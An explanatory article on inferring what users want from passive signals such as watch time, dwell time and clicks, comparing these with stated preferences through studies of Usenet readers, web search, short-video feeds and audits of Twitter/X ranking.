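# Inferring what users want from passive behavioural signals

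## Inferring a preference and asking for one

Preference inference means working out what people want from how they behave, without asking them. Search engines, news sites, video feeds and chatbots do it, often from passive signals, which software records while a person is doing something else. Examples are how long a page stays open, how the mouse moves and how fast someone chooses. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) trace the idea, which predates the software, to economists, who since Vilfredo Pareto have distrusted any measure of what people want other than observed behaviour.

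A woman watches a ninety-second clip about baking bread to the end without pressing any button. The app has to choose what to show her next, so its software must infer whether she wants more videos like it. TikTok (2023) counts finishing a longer video as a "strong indicator of interest" and gives it more weight than, for instance, whether the viewer and creator live in the same country.

The woman's stated preference is what she would say she wants if the app asked her. Her revealed preference is what an observer would infer she wants from what she did, which in this case is bread videos. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse wanting after thinking it over. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) uses the term "considered preferences" for much the same thing, defining them as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set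 of options and enough self-control.

The preference inferred from a person's behaviour can differ from the one they state when asked. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) measured both in the same young adults. Participants scrolled through a mock feed of eight posts, and the researchers treated the posts they engaged with as their revealed preference. For stated preference, participants divided a budget of coins among kinds of content, giving more coins to what they wanted to see more of. The study counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that category one coin or none.

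Engineers distinguish between explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a rating, survey answer or button press that someone gives in order to inform the system. Implicit feedback is behaviour, such as a click or viewing time, that the system treats as if it were a rating. A higher number means something different in each case. Five stars express more liking than two, whereas watching five bread videos instead of two mainly strengthens the evidence that the person likes bread at all. The like button is hard to classify. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, counts it as engagement, together with clicks, comments and watch time, partly because other users can see it.

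### From a finished video to the next one

Using a finished clip to decide what to show a user next requires three inferences. The first is from the recorded signal to a mental state (the clip played to the end, so she enjoyed it). The second is from the mental state to a preference (she enjoyed it, so she wants more like it). The third is from the preference to what the system should do (she wants more, so the app should show her more).

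Inferring a viewer's mental state from watch time fails if she dozed off or was looking out of the window. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem from inside YouTube Shorts, Google's feed of short videos. A long watch there can come from enjoyment or from just letting the feed run, and a short one from dislike, quick satisfaction or hunting for something else. Counting seconds also favours long videos, while counting the share watched favours short ones, which are easier to finish. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Koutroumpas, Segura and colleagues, 2025) notes that a long dwell time (the time a web page stays in front of someone) can likewise reflect engagement or confusion.

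Google's engineers first predict how much of a video someone will watch from their habits, the video's length and the kind of session, and then look for viewing that the prediction doesn't explain. In a 14-day trial on YouTube Shorts, the method raised the main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%. The model separately scores how much someone is likely to watch and how positively they are likely to react. Chang and colleagues found that liked and disliked videos hardly differed on the watching score, which bears directly on the case of the woman on the bus.

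Even if the clip did absorb her, she may not want another. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that people reply to a post because it makes them angry, click on something to find out what it is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) examined how long people watched videos that users had reported as unwanted, and its statistical model needed a separate case for views that lasted longer than the video itself. Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones, which Morewedge and colleagues read as a conflict between "shoulds" and "wants". The woman may also have no use for another bread video because she now has her recipe.

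Even a correct reading of what a user wants doesn't settle what to recommend. In an account of its recommendation system, YouTube (2021) acknowledges that someone may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but it declines to recommend them because of the quality of the information. That reason would remain however accurately YouTube measured what the viewer wanted. How strongly to react to a signal is a separate choice. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) ran automated sessions that either skipped every video after three seconds or watched relevant ones for longer. Watch-time differences of between 3 and 60 seconds shifted the recommendations early, and the shift lasted to the fiftieth video. Because the sessions were automated, they show how sensitive the feed is to watch time but not whether users would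 welcome the resulting recommendations.

### The case for watching and the case for asking

Passive signals can mislead in many ways, and they are appealing mostly because they are plentiful. Everyone who opens the app produces viewing times without any effort, but few people answer surveys. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys and 4.4% for surveys by post. At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, most platforms said that fewer than 10% of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. Chatbot users seldom press feedback buttons either. This inaction is poor evidence that users are content. Only 0.72% of Meta's users switched on a setting that hides like counts, but 35% kept it when it was on by default.

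Behaviour can also reveal wants that a person would never think to mention. A tennis fan who has never played a jazz video may enjoy one that other tennis fans watch.

Asking users has the advantage that their answers are about the preference itself, so nobody has to guess whether someone who finished a video enjoyed it or fell asleep. A question can also separate preferences that look the same in behaviour. For example, someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of survey that TikTok puts into its feed. One offers "I like it", "I don't like it" and a neutral option; the other concerns whether a video is suitable for the platform, and offers a list of reasons to anyone who objects. Asking also keeps the person in control. She knows that she has answered, and she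 can decline or change her mind, whereas she can hardly correct a guess that she doesn't know about.

Platforms try to combine asking with inferring by surveying a few users and predicting how everyone else would answer. YouTube, for example, asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, then trains a model on the replies to predict the ratings other viewers would have given. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlate with real answers at only about 0.2, which in a simple linear model means they explain 4% of the variation in those answers.

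Asking users what they want has its own faults, most obviously that some people don't answer. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) trained a model on customer-service chats that customers had rated and applied it to unrated chats. The customers who gave no rating had probably had worse experiences, which the ratings alone could not show. At TikTok, Yu and colleagues correct for missing answers by weighting the ones they receive, so an answer from someone who had a one in ten chance of responding counts ten times. This improved predictions for users reluctant to answer, but they could check those predictions only against people who eventually did, and they concede that some of those people may have answered at random.

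The wording of a survey question also affects the answers. Platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that asking people whether a post angers them often gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. They also said that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales. YouTube once offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", presumably to spread out the high ratings. A company can also abuse this sensitivity to wording by trying out versions until an innocuous question yields support for a decision it already favours.

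People may also give answers meant to make them look good. *Critiquing Self-report Practices for Human Mental and Wellbeing Computing at Ubicomp* (Gao, Ananthan and colleagues, 2023) lists this problem alongside faulty memory, a tendency to agree, question order and momentary mood. Such answers are hard to spot. If a viewer asks for documentaries but watches gossip, her viewing record doesn't show whether she is trying to look good or sincerely stating her reflective preference.

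People can't put some of their wants into words. In an example from Morewedge and colleagues, people know that certain nachos are better but often have no access to how they reached that judgement. This is a stronger objection to asking people to describe their taste than to asking whether they liked one particular thing. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news categories that 698 readers had named as interests with the ones they clicked most. The average overlap was only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical lists). Preferences can also be inconsistent, so even an honest answer may not stay true for long.

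### What counts as the right answer

Researchers need ground truth to check whether an inference is right, and for states of mind they usually use what people say about themselves. Gao and colleagues reviewed 49 papers that used phones and wearable devices to detect states such as stress, mood and engagement, and 46 of them used self-report as ground truth. That share is probably inflated, because the search only picked up papers containing "questionnaire", "survey" or "self-report". According to *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals* (2025), laboratory studies often label people as stressed when they are doing a task designed to cause stress, and support the label with questionnaires or, in one dataset, measurements of the hormone cortisol. It is hard to think of a task that would guarantee a preference in the same way, such as wanting more bread videos.

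When a study scores a sensor against people's answers, it treats the answers as correct. The sensor can at best match them, and any disagreement counts as the sensor's error, even if the person misremembered or lied. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* (2026) followed 245 people with depression through 23,812 short questionnaires. Models using phone and watch data beat chance on 12 of the 15 questions. This is decent evidence that the devices pick up some of what people would have said, but it cannot show that the sensor data is more accurate than the answers.

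The same limit applies to direct comparisons. *Metaheuristic-optimized cross-modal attention networks for multimodal mental health assessment in college students* (2026) reports 64.2% accuracy for depression from sensors alone, 68.5% from the previous week's survey answers and 73.1% from both. But the target was also a questionnaire score, so a student who habitually chooses negative answers would make the earlier answers look like good predictors.

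Physiological signals and self-reports can disagree. For *Investigating the Reliability of Self-report Data in the Wild*, Gao, Rahaman and colleagues (2021) gave wristbands to 23 high-school students and collected 488 reports of how engaged they had felt in class. In one lesson, two students with very similar skin-conductance traces rated their engagement at 4.2 and 3.2 out of 5, while a third with a quite different trace gave 4.4. The researchers wonder whether to believe the ratings or the traces. Three students can only illustrate the problem, and skin conductance also rises with physical effort, so the mismatch does not show that the students' ratings were wrong.

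Other measures of preference are also incomplete. The simplest is later choice, such as whether she takes bread when it is offered again. But a later choice is also behaviour, so it has the same ambiguity, and it depends on circumstances. Employees save more when the money comes out of future raises than when it cuts their present pay, so the same person can look thrifty or careless depending on how the saving is offered. Habit also affects later choices. Morewedge and colleagues report that after researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, those users spent 22% less time on Facebook than before.

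Regret is closer to reflective preference, but measuring it requires asking users, which brings back the problems of non-response and faulty recall. Users also don't regret missing videos they were never shown.

How often users return to a service is easy to count, but it is weak evidence of what they think of any single video. People also return out of habit or because they have no alternative, and the result depends on how long one waits before measuring. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality filters. They were more active than other users after a month but less active after two years.

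Well-being matters most to the person, but it is the least sensitive measure. Cunningham and colleagues summarise experiments in which even large changes to ranking typically moved it by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, though they warn against concluding that platforms have no effect. The measure is useless for judging one guess about one clip, and it usually relies on self-report again.

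### Base rate, precision and recall

A score on any measure means little unless the reader knows the base rate, which is how common the thing being predicted is. Suppose the app has ten clips to choose from and the woman would want three of them, so the base rate is 3 in 10, or 30%. The software predicts that she wants four clips, and two of those are among her three. Precision is the share of the predicted clips that she wants, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. Recall is the share of the clips she wants that the software predicted, here 2 out of 3, or 67%.

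Picking clips blindly would give a precision of about 30%, so the signals have added 20 points. If she had wanted eight of the ten clips, a precision of 80% would have been no better than blind picking. Accuracy doesn't show this improvement. The software sorted seven of the ten clips correctly, including the five it rightly left out, but a program that predicts she wants nothing would also get seven right, with a recall of zero. There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. For example, recommending all ten clips would find everything she wants but reduce precision to 30%.

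*When Exposure Is Not Attention* reports that, for 77% of its news readers, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. When the lists of stated interests were shuffled among readers, 62% still matched, because some categories are popular with nearly everyone. Using each reader's own list instead of a shuffled one therefore raised the match rate by about 15 percentage points.

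Passive sensing often lacks even that check. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* (2026) reviews two earlier attempts to predict people's mood from their phones and finds that neither compared its predictions with the person's own average mood. One reported a correlation of about 0.59 between predicted and observed mood, but it is unclear how much of that came from the phone data and how much from knowing that some people are usually sadder than others.

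## Reading time in web search and news

Reading time was one of the first passive signals that researchers compared with people's own ratings. Morita and Shinoda (1994) pointed out in *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval* that in the early 1990s, programs that filtered news and messages depended heavily on readers to describe their own interests. One such program, NewsWeeder, asked readers after each page to mark on a long bar how interesting it had been. *Learning Personal Preferences on Online Newspaper Articles from User Behaviors*, an early study of an online newspaper, gives two reasons for observing readers instead: scoring pages takes mental effort, and some interests are unconscious.

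### Early studies of news readers

Morita and Shinoda observed eight people for six weeks as they read Usenet, a system of online discussion groups. Oard and Kim, in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* (2001), report that reading time correlated strongly with the ratings these readers gave. Morita and Shinoda also simulated a filter that treated every message read for more than 20 seconds as relevant. It achieved better precision and recall than a filter using the messages that readers had explicitly rated as relevant. With only eight readers, this result may depend heavily on a few people's habits.

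In *GroupLens*, Konstan, Miller and colleagues (1997) tested the idea on more people. Their seven-week trial in 1996 collected 47,569 ratings on a five-point scale from 250 volunteers. Rating an article took at most one extra keystroke, but in busy groups users rated as few as 1% to 2% of the articles, and more than half of those who signed up stopped rating actively after a couple of weeks. Predictions based on reading time were nearly as accurate as predictions based on ratings, and people spent longer on articles they rated highly, regardless of the articles' length.

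Results from the wider web were less consistent. For *Implicit Interest Indicators*, Claypool, Le and colleagues (2001) built a browser that recorded what people did on each page and asked them to rate it as they left. More than 80 people viewed over 2,500 pages. Time on the page and the amount of scrolling both correlated strongly with the ratings, while the number of clicks did not. In *Curious Browsers*, a set of slides about the project, Brown and Claypool (2003) give median times between 13.4 and 26.8 seconds for the five ratings. They report that time predicted ratings with about 70% accuracy, but they counted a prediction as wrong only if it missed by more than two points, so a program that rated every page 3 out of 5 would never be wrong. In a second study, with about 80 people and 1,000 pages, time on the page was no longer a statistically significant predictor.

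Another browser study from 2001, by Jung, found almost the reverse of the first result, with mouse clicks predicting interest best and time predicting it poorly. Kim and Chan note in *Implicit Indicators for Interesting Web Pages* (2005) that Jung's timings included page download time. The two results may therefore differ partly because the browsers counted different things as reading time.

### Seven students over fourteen weeks

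Kelly and Belkin (2001) reported a finding from news research that preference was the main influence on how long people spent with an article. Their later study, *Display Time as Implicit Feedback* (2004), suggested that this was specific to news. They gave laptops to seven doctoral students and recorded everything the students did on them for fourteen weeks. Once a week, each student sorted a selection of the pages they had viewed by task, such as shopping or writing a dissertation, and rated how useful each page had been for that task on a seven-point scale. Together the students rated 4,845 pages.

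Display time varied significantly with usefulness for only one of the seven students, but with the task for five of them. One student, for example, kept news pages open longer than shopping pages, and another kept news pages open longer than pages about jobs. Kelly and Belkin concluded that display time alone was likely to fail as a measure of people's preferences.

Seven students are too few to show that reading time is uninformative, and Kelly and Belkin didn't claim that their results would generalise. The students had also chosen to open these pages and found most of them useful, with average ratings from 4.6 to 6.1 out of 7. Usenet readers typically wanted only 5% to 30% of the articles, and could dismiss the rest in a few seconds. This difference could explain much of the conflict. Reading time may distinguish pages that people reject at once from pages they read, without ranking the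 ones they read. The one student with a significant result fits this explanation, because the clear differences in time were between pages rated 1 and pages rated 6 or 7.

The study also showed how easily reading time can be mismeasured. The timing software on the laptops kept shutting down, so Kelly and Belkin had a second set of timings from a proxy, a server that handled the students' page requests. For the 2,776 pages with both timings, the correlation between the two was practically zero (0.013), a mismatch they could not have found from server records alone. They discarded the proxy timings, which left them with 58% of their data.

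### What else keeps a page open

Length is the most obvious influence on reading time apart from interest, but it mattered little on Usenet. The kind of text did matter in an experiment that Oard and Kim cite. People spent longer on relevant journal abstracts than earlier readers had spent on relevant Usenet messages, so a 20-second rule that works for messages could misjudge abstracts.

People also slow down when a page is difficult. Web designers often treat a long task time as a sign of effort, and therefore of a bad website. But *Efficiently Engaging*, an analysis of 128 remote usability tests, found that people often took longer because they found the content meaningful, engaging or surprising.

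The task determines whether a long visit is desirable. One student in Kelly and Belkin's study listed 33 tasks, including checking a train schedule and doing research for a dissertation. A good timetable takes little time to read, so a short visit may mean that the page gave the student what they wanted.

Familiarity with a topic has a similar effect, since an expert may need only a moment to find the one new result in a paper that takes a beginner half an hour to read. In an earlier pilot study, Kelly and Belkin found that familiarity complicated the link between time and relevance. People may also not reread a page they already know. Kim and Chan tried to allow for this by keeping only the longest visit to each page. Time was then related to interest for eight of their eleven participants, compared with seven when they used all visits, which is too small a difference to show whether this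 helped.

A page can also stay open while nobody is reading it. To measure this, Kim and Chan recorded how long each page was open, how long its window was active and, with a camera that took a picture every two seconds, how long the user faced the screen. All three measures were related to interest for eight of the eleven participants. Kim and Chan had expected the camera to give the best results, and they suspect it didn't because people hardly looked away. Each participant spent only two hours at the computer, in sessions of up to an hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about tabs that people leave open overnight.

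### Fitting the threshold to the task

Software can use a different time threshold for each task if people need longer for some tasks than for others. White and Kelly tried this in *A Study on the Effects of Personalization and Task Information* (2006), using the records of the same seven students. They sorted the students' tasks into nine groups and set each group's threshold from the median display times in a sample of 412 pages. The thresholds ranged from 4 seconds for jobs, careers and funding to 29 seconds for teaching, compared with a single threshold of 11 seconds for all tasks.

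Their software treated a page as relevant if it had stayed open for at least the threshold time. It then took six terms from the pages that had passed, added them to the student's search query and searched again. The students' usefulness ratings showed how many of the new results were relevant. White and Kelly compared four versions of the threshold after the software had used 20 pages:

| Threshold fitted to | Change in average precision | Change in precision of the top ten results |
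|---|---|---|
| Task | +20% | +44% |
| Student | −26% | −20% |
| Both task and student | −8% | −2% |

The changes are relative to the single 11-second threshold, so a 44% gain means 1.44 times as many relevant results in the top ten, not 44 percentage points more.

Fitting the threshold to the person made the results worse. White and Kelly suggest this is because people doing the same kind of task behave more alike than one person does across different tasks. A personal threshold is based on both a student's quick look at the weather and an afternoon of research. Setting a threshold for each combination of student and task should avoid this problem, but the sample had no pages for some combinations.

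At first, after only two pages, the task-fitted thresholds did worse than the single one, and the figures for 20 pages come from at most 14 search tasks. All four versions used time, so the experiment doesn't show how much better they were than ignoring time and treating every opened page as relevant, which would have been right for about 59% of the pages in the collection.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Using dwell time as an implicit measure of usefulness*, tested the idea on 32 new people, who each searched for four tasks and saved the pages they found useful. For each type of task, the researchers looked for the dwell time that best separated saved pages from the rest. This threshold again depended on the task. Even with separate thresholds, dwell time alone predicted usefulness acceptably for factual tasks but not for intellectual ones.

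Fitted thresholds also require the software to know what task the user is doing. The seven students had labelled their own tasks, but a search engine would have to ask its users, which again demands effort from them, or infer the task from still more behaviour, which again involves guessing.

### What a click on a search result means

Search engines can also learn from which results people click. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues studied what clicks mean by tracking students' eyes as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked on the first far more often.

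To test whether people clicked the first result simply because it was better, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some participants in a second experiment and asked judges which looked more relevant. In the 28 cases where the judges preferred the result now in first place, participants clicked only that result 15 times and only the other once. In the 36 cases where the judges preferred the second result, participants clicked only the first 10 times and only the second 7 times. Relevance clearly affected the clicks, but being on top was enough to cancel the advantage of a better result. Only five people in the swapped group had usable eye data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

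Clicks also depend on the other results shown. When the researchers showed Google's results in reverse order, which put the weaker ones on top, participants clicked on results that were less relevant on average. So a click is poor evidence that a result is good in any absolute sense.

A click is better evidence that a searcher prefers one result to another than that the result is good. Suppose someone skips the second result and clicks the third. People mostly read the list from the top, so she probably saw the second result and preferred the third. Preferences inferred this way agreed with human judges 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for agreement between judges. However, a click on only the first result reveals no preference, because there is nothing above it to skip. The method also doesn't show whether the third result was good or just the least bad. And it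 needs a list of alternatives, which a chatbot's single answer doesn't provide, so researchers studying chatbots have looked at how people's eyes and mouse move over the text.

Attention also can't replace clicks as a signal of what people want. In *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025) asked 47 people to imagine they were shopping with Google and recorded 2,776 pages of results. Display advertisements drew a much larger share of participants' looks than earlier work had suggested, but participants chose one in only about 12% of the trials.

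### Duration bias in short video

Viewers of a short-video feed typically see one clip at a time instead of choosing from a list, so watch time becomes important again. Length is a bigger problem here than it was on Usenet, because a clip's length limits how long anyone can watch it without replaying it. Researchers call the resulting distortion duration bias.

Suppose a viewer watches a 10-second clip to the end and leaves a 60-second clip after 15 seconds. Her watch time suggests she preferred the longer clip, but the share she watched suggests she preferred the shorter one (100% against 25%). Neither comparison is fair, because counting seconds favours the longer clip, and the shorter one may have ended before she had decided whether she liked it.

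One correction for clip length compares each view with other views of clips about as long. A viewer might leave a 60-second clip after 15 seconds and finish a 10-second clip. If people typically leave 60-second clips after 12 seconds and finish 10-second clips, her first view is slightly longer than usual and her second is normal. Another correction estimates how long she would have watched if the clip had been long enough. For the 60-second clip, that is 15 seconds, because she left. For the 10-second clip, it is at least 10 seconds but could be 40, and a model has to estimate the rest from other data. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites both approaches in its review of earlier work.

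Recent systems, including the 2026 method from YouTube Shorts, also correct for the viewer's habits, and Facebook has used survey answers to correct watch time on Reels. Zou and colleagues' simpler rule compares the share of a video that someone watched with that person's average share. This allows for patient and impatient viewers, but it doesn't remove duration bias. If the viewer's average is 50%, she has to watch more than 5 seconds of the short clip to count as interested, but more than 30 seconds of the long one. Her 15 seconds of the long clip wouldn't count as interest, even though most people left it sooner.

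### Videos that people put up with

Zou and colleagues developed their rule to detect what they call tolerance, when someone continues with a video or product page despite realising that it doesn't interest them. They distinguish this from hesitation, when someone needs more time or information to decide, though most systems would record both as interest.

The researchers first ran two surveys through a Chinese website for software developers, which drew 6,644 and 3,864 responses, of which 5,556 and 2,879 remained after screening. 94% of respondents said they had at some point hesitated over a recommendation. When they had spent a considerable time on something and then realised it didn't interest them, 59% felt frustrated or annoyed, or felt they had wasted their time. 70% said they would eventually stop using a platform that kept causing this. These answers show that people recognise and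 dislike the experience, but not how much of what they watch is tolerated. Saying yes to a hypothetical question about leaving is also weak evidence that someone would leave.

Records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, supported the same conclusion. In two periods with about 26,000 users each, people who watched a smaller share of each video one week were more likely to watch fewer videos the next. But someone tired of the app for any other reason would also watch less of each video and then use the app less.

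The online experiments are stronger evidence because they changed the recommendations and compared the outcome with control groups. They ran for seven days on a Chinese video platform, with 80,000 users in each of four test groups. The platform's software had treated every click as a sign of interest. In the new versions, a click counted fully only if the person then watched a larger share of the video than their average. One version treated the remaining clicks as signs of disinterest, and the other treated them as weak signs of interest, with less weight the further the viewing fell below the person's average. The share of users who came back the next day rose by 0.67% in one round of tests and 0.36% in the other, while dwell time fell.

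Zou and colleagues suggest that the lost time was mostly time people hadn't enjoyed. This is plausible, and the result is a good reason not to treat longer viewing as success in itself. However, the experiments tested a rule about watch time and didn't measure how people felt. The rule also fits the definition of tolerance badly. A person who gives up on a video early has stopped tolerating it, while a bored person who lets it play to the end has tolerated all of it but counts as interested under the rule.

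## What X's feed learned from behaviour and what its users said they wanted

People also spend time on things they enjoy in the moment but would rather have less of. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, leaving the host to decide whether to refill it. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away. A host who goes only by what the guest ate will refill the bowl, and may make things worse while trying to be kind. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be safe.

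The host stands for a platform that wants its users to be happy but can only see what they do. Kleinberg and colleagues leave profit out of their model to show that such a platform could still serve its users badly.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

The model treats each user as two decision-makers. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a reflective self looks ahead and decides whether a visit is worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. The user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos, and four numbers determine what happens:

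- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user moves on to the next one without considering leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

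A visit has two phases. At first the reflective self wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net value of *v* − *W*. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the items keep hooking the impulsive self. This lasts another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs *W*, because it takes up time and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases gives:

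Average number of items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Average net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't visit. The platform can measure how many items people view but not what they get out of them.

Suppose that *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.5. The user then wants two items on average, which are worth 4 to her in total. If the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, her visits get longer and worse:

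| Moreishness (*p*) | Average number of items | Average net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The user's visits are longest at exactly the point where they are worth nothing to her. Slightly beyond that point, she quits. An engineer watching only the engagement figures would see them rise steadily and then collapse.

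Visits can also get longer for a good reason. If *p* is 0 and *q* is 0.8, the user again views five items on average, but her net value is 10 instead of 1. The platform can't use the average length of a visit to distinguish these two cases.

Moreish content isn't always bad for people, since it may also be better. In the example, if raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 also raised *v* from 3 to 4, her net value would go up from 4 to 5. Engagement can also be misleading even without an impulsive self. Someone who needs a long series of instructional videos, when one short video would have been enough, is engaged for longer but worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer with items that are worth less.

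This is a theory, and it assumes that users can judge how much an average visit is worth to them. People who overestimate this might keep coming back for visits that leave them worse off. But the theory does suggest testing content by asking people how satisfied they are after a visit. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit and then starts to fall, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish. Collecting more behavioural data wouldn't settle the matter. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) compare such data to sonar. A submarine's crew can turn echoes into distances only because they know how sound travels through water, and a platform likewise needs to know how users' wants turn into behaviour.

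### What Twitter users said about their tweets

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter in February 2023, a few months before it became X. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

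The researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for them and covered the page so they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. They then showed each person both sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

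This design deals with two objections to earlier research. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets whatever the algorithm does, so the researchers compared the algorithm's selection with the chronological tweets. An algorithm that picks the angriest of those tweets might also be giving people what they would have picked themselves, so the researchers asked users what they wanted to see.

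The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and one of 0.8 SD is large.

| Outcome | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |
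| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other political side afterwards | −0.17 |

Overall, people said they wanted the tweets the algorithm picked slightly more than those in the chronological feed, so the audit doesn't show that they would have been happier with a chronological feed. But the political tweets the algorithm picked were much angrier, and people wanted them somewhat less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed, so the algorithm did clearly better by that measure but only slightly better by people's own ratings.

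The language model GPT-4 gave broadly similar answers when the researchers asked it the same questions about the tweets, so the anger isn't just a matter of how readers interpreted them. Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety after seeing the algorithm's tweets, but also more happiness. The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because they assumed this would make people return.

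### A feed ranked by people's answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a feed based on stated preferences. Each person had rated about twenty tweets. The researchers scored a "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, then filled the new feed with the person's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

The feed based on what users said they wanted contained less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than the algorithm's feed, and it was less partisan and less hostile. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell mainly because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. So the more pleasant feed people had asked for was pleasant partly because fewer people in it disagreed with them. The two feeds didn't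 differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

This echo effect may depend partly on how the researchers built the feed. With only three possible answers, many tweets must have had the same score, so the rule for breaking ties mattered. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets that weren't hostile to an out-group, instead of at random, the feed contained much less hostility and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. But that rule reflects the researchers' judgement about what is good for public debate, not something users had asked for.

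Twenty tweets per person is also a very small pool, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Some people might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if the pool had included any. A platform could choose from far more tweets, but it would have to predict most of its users' answers, whereas the researchers already had the answers for their pool.

The audit also captured only one point in time, so it can't show whether people would have stayed with such a feed, or what authors would have written if anger had stopped helping their posts spread. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that an algorithm has shown them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats.

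### Values, likes and replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked at people's broader values instead of their opinions of single posts. The researchers recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants stated their own values on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scale, which covers 19 values such as tradition, achievement and caring. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed. The researchers then compared all the posts from accounts that participants followed with those the algorithm promoted to their "For You" feed.

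The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Participants' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm amplified. So people tended to follow accounts that shared their values, and the algorithm then tended to promote the posts that shared them least.

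The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, the figures were −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The difference between the parties therefore looks reliable, but the evidence doesn't show that the feed worked against Republicans' values. Among broad groups of values, the algorithm most promoted the one that includes tradition, security and obeying rules, and most demoted the one that includes caring for others and protecting nature.

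To find out why, Epstein and colleagues recorded what participants did on X for the next 24 hours and compared the values in the posts they reacted to with their own:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with. Replies didn't follow this pattern, probably because people often reply to argue. They made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but in code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which Democrats argue with posts they object to, and the algorithm treats their replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts.

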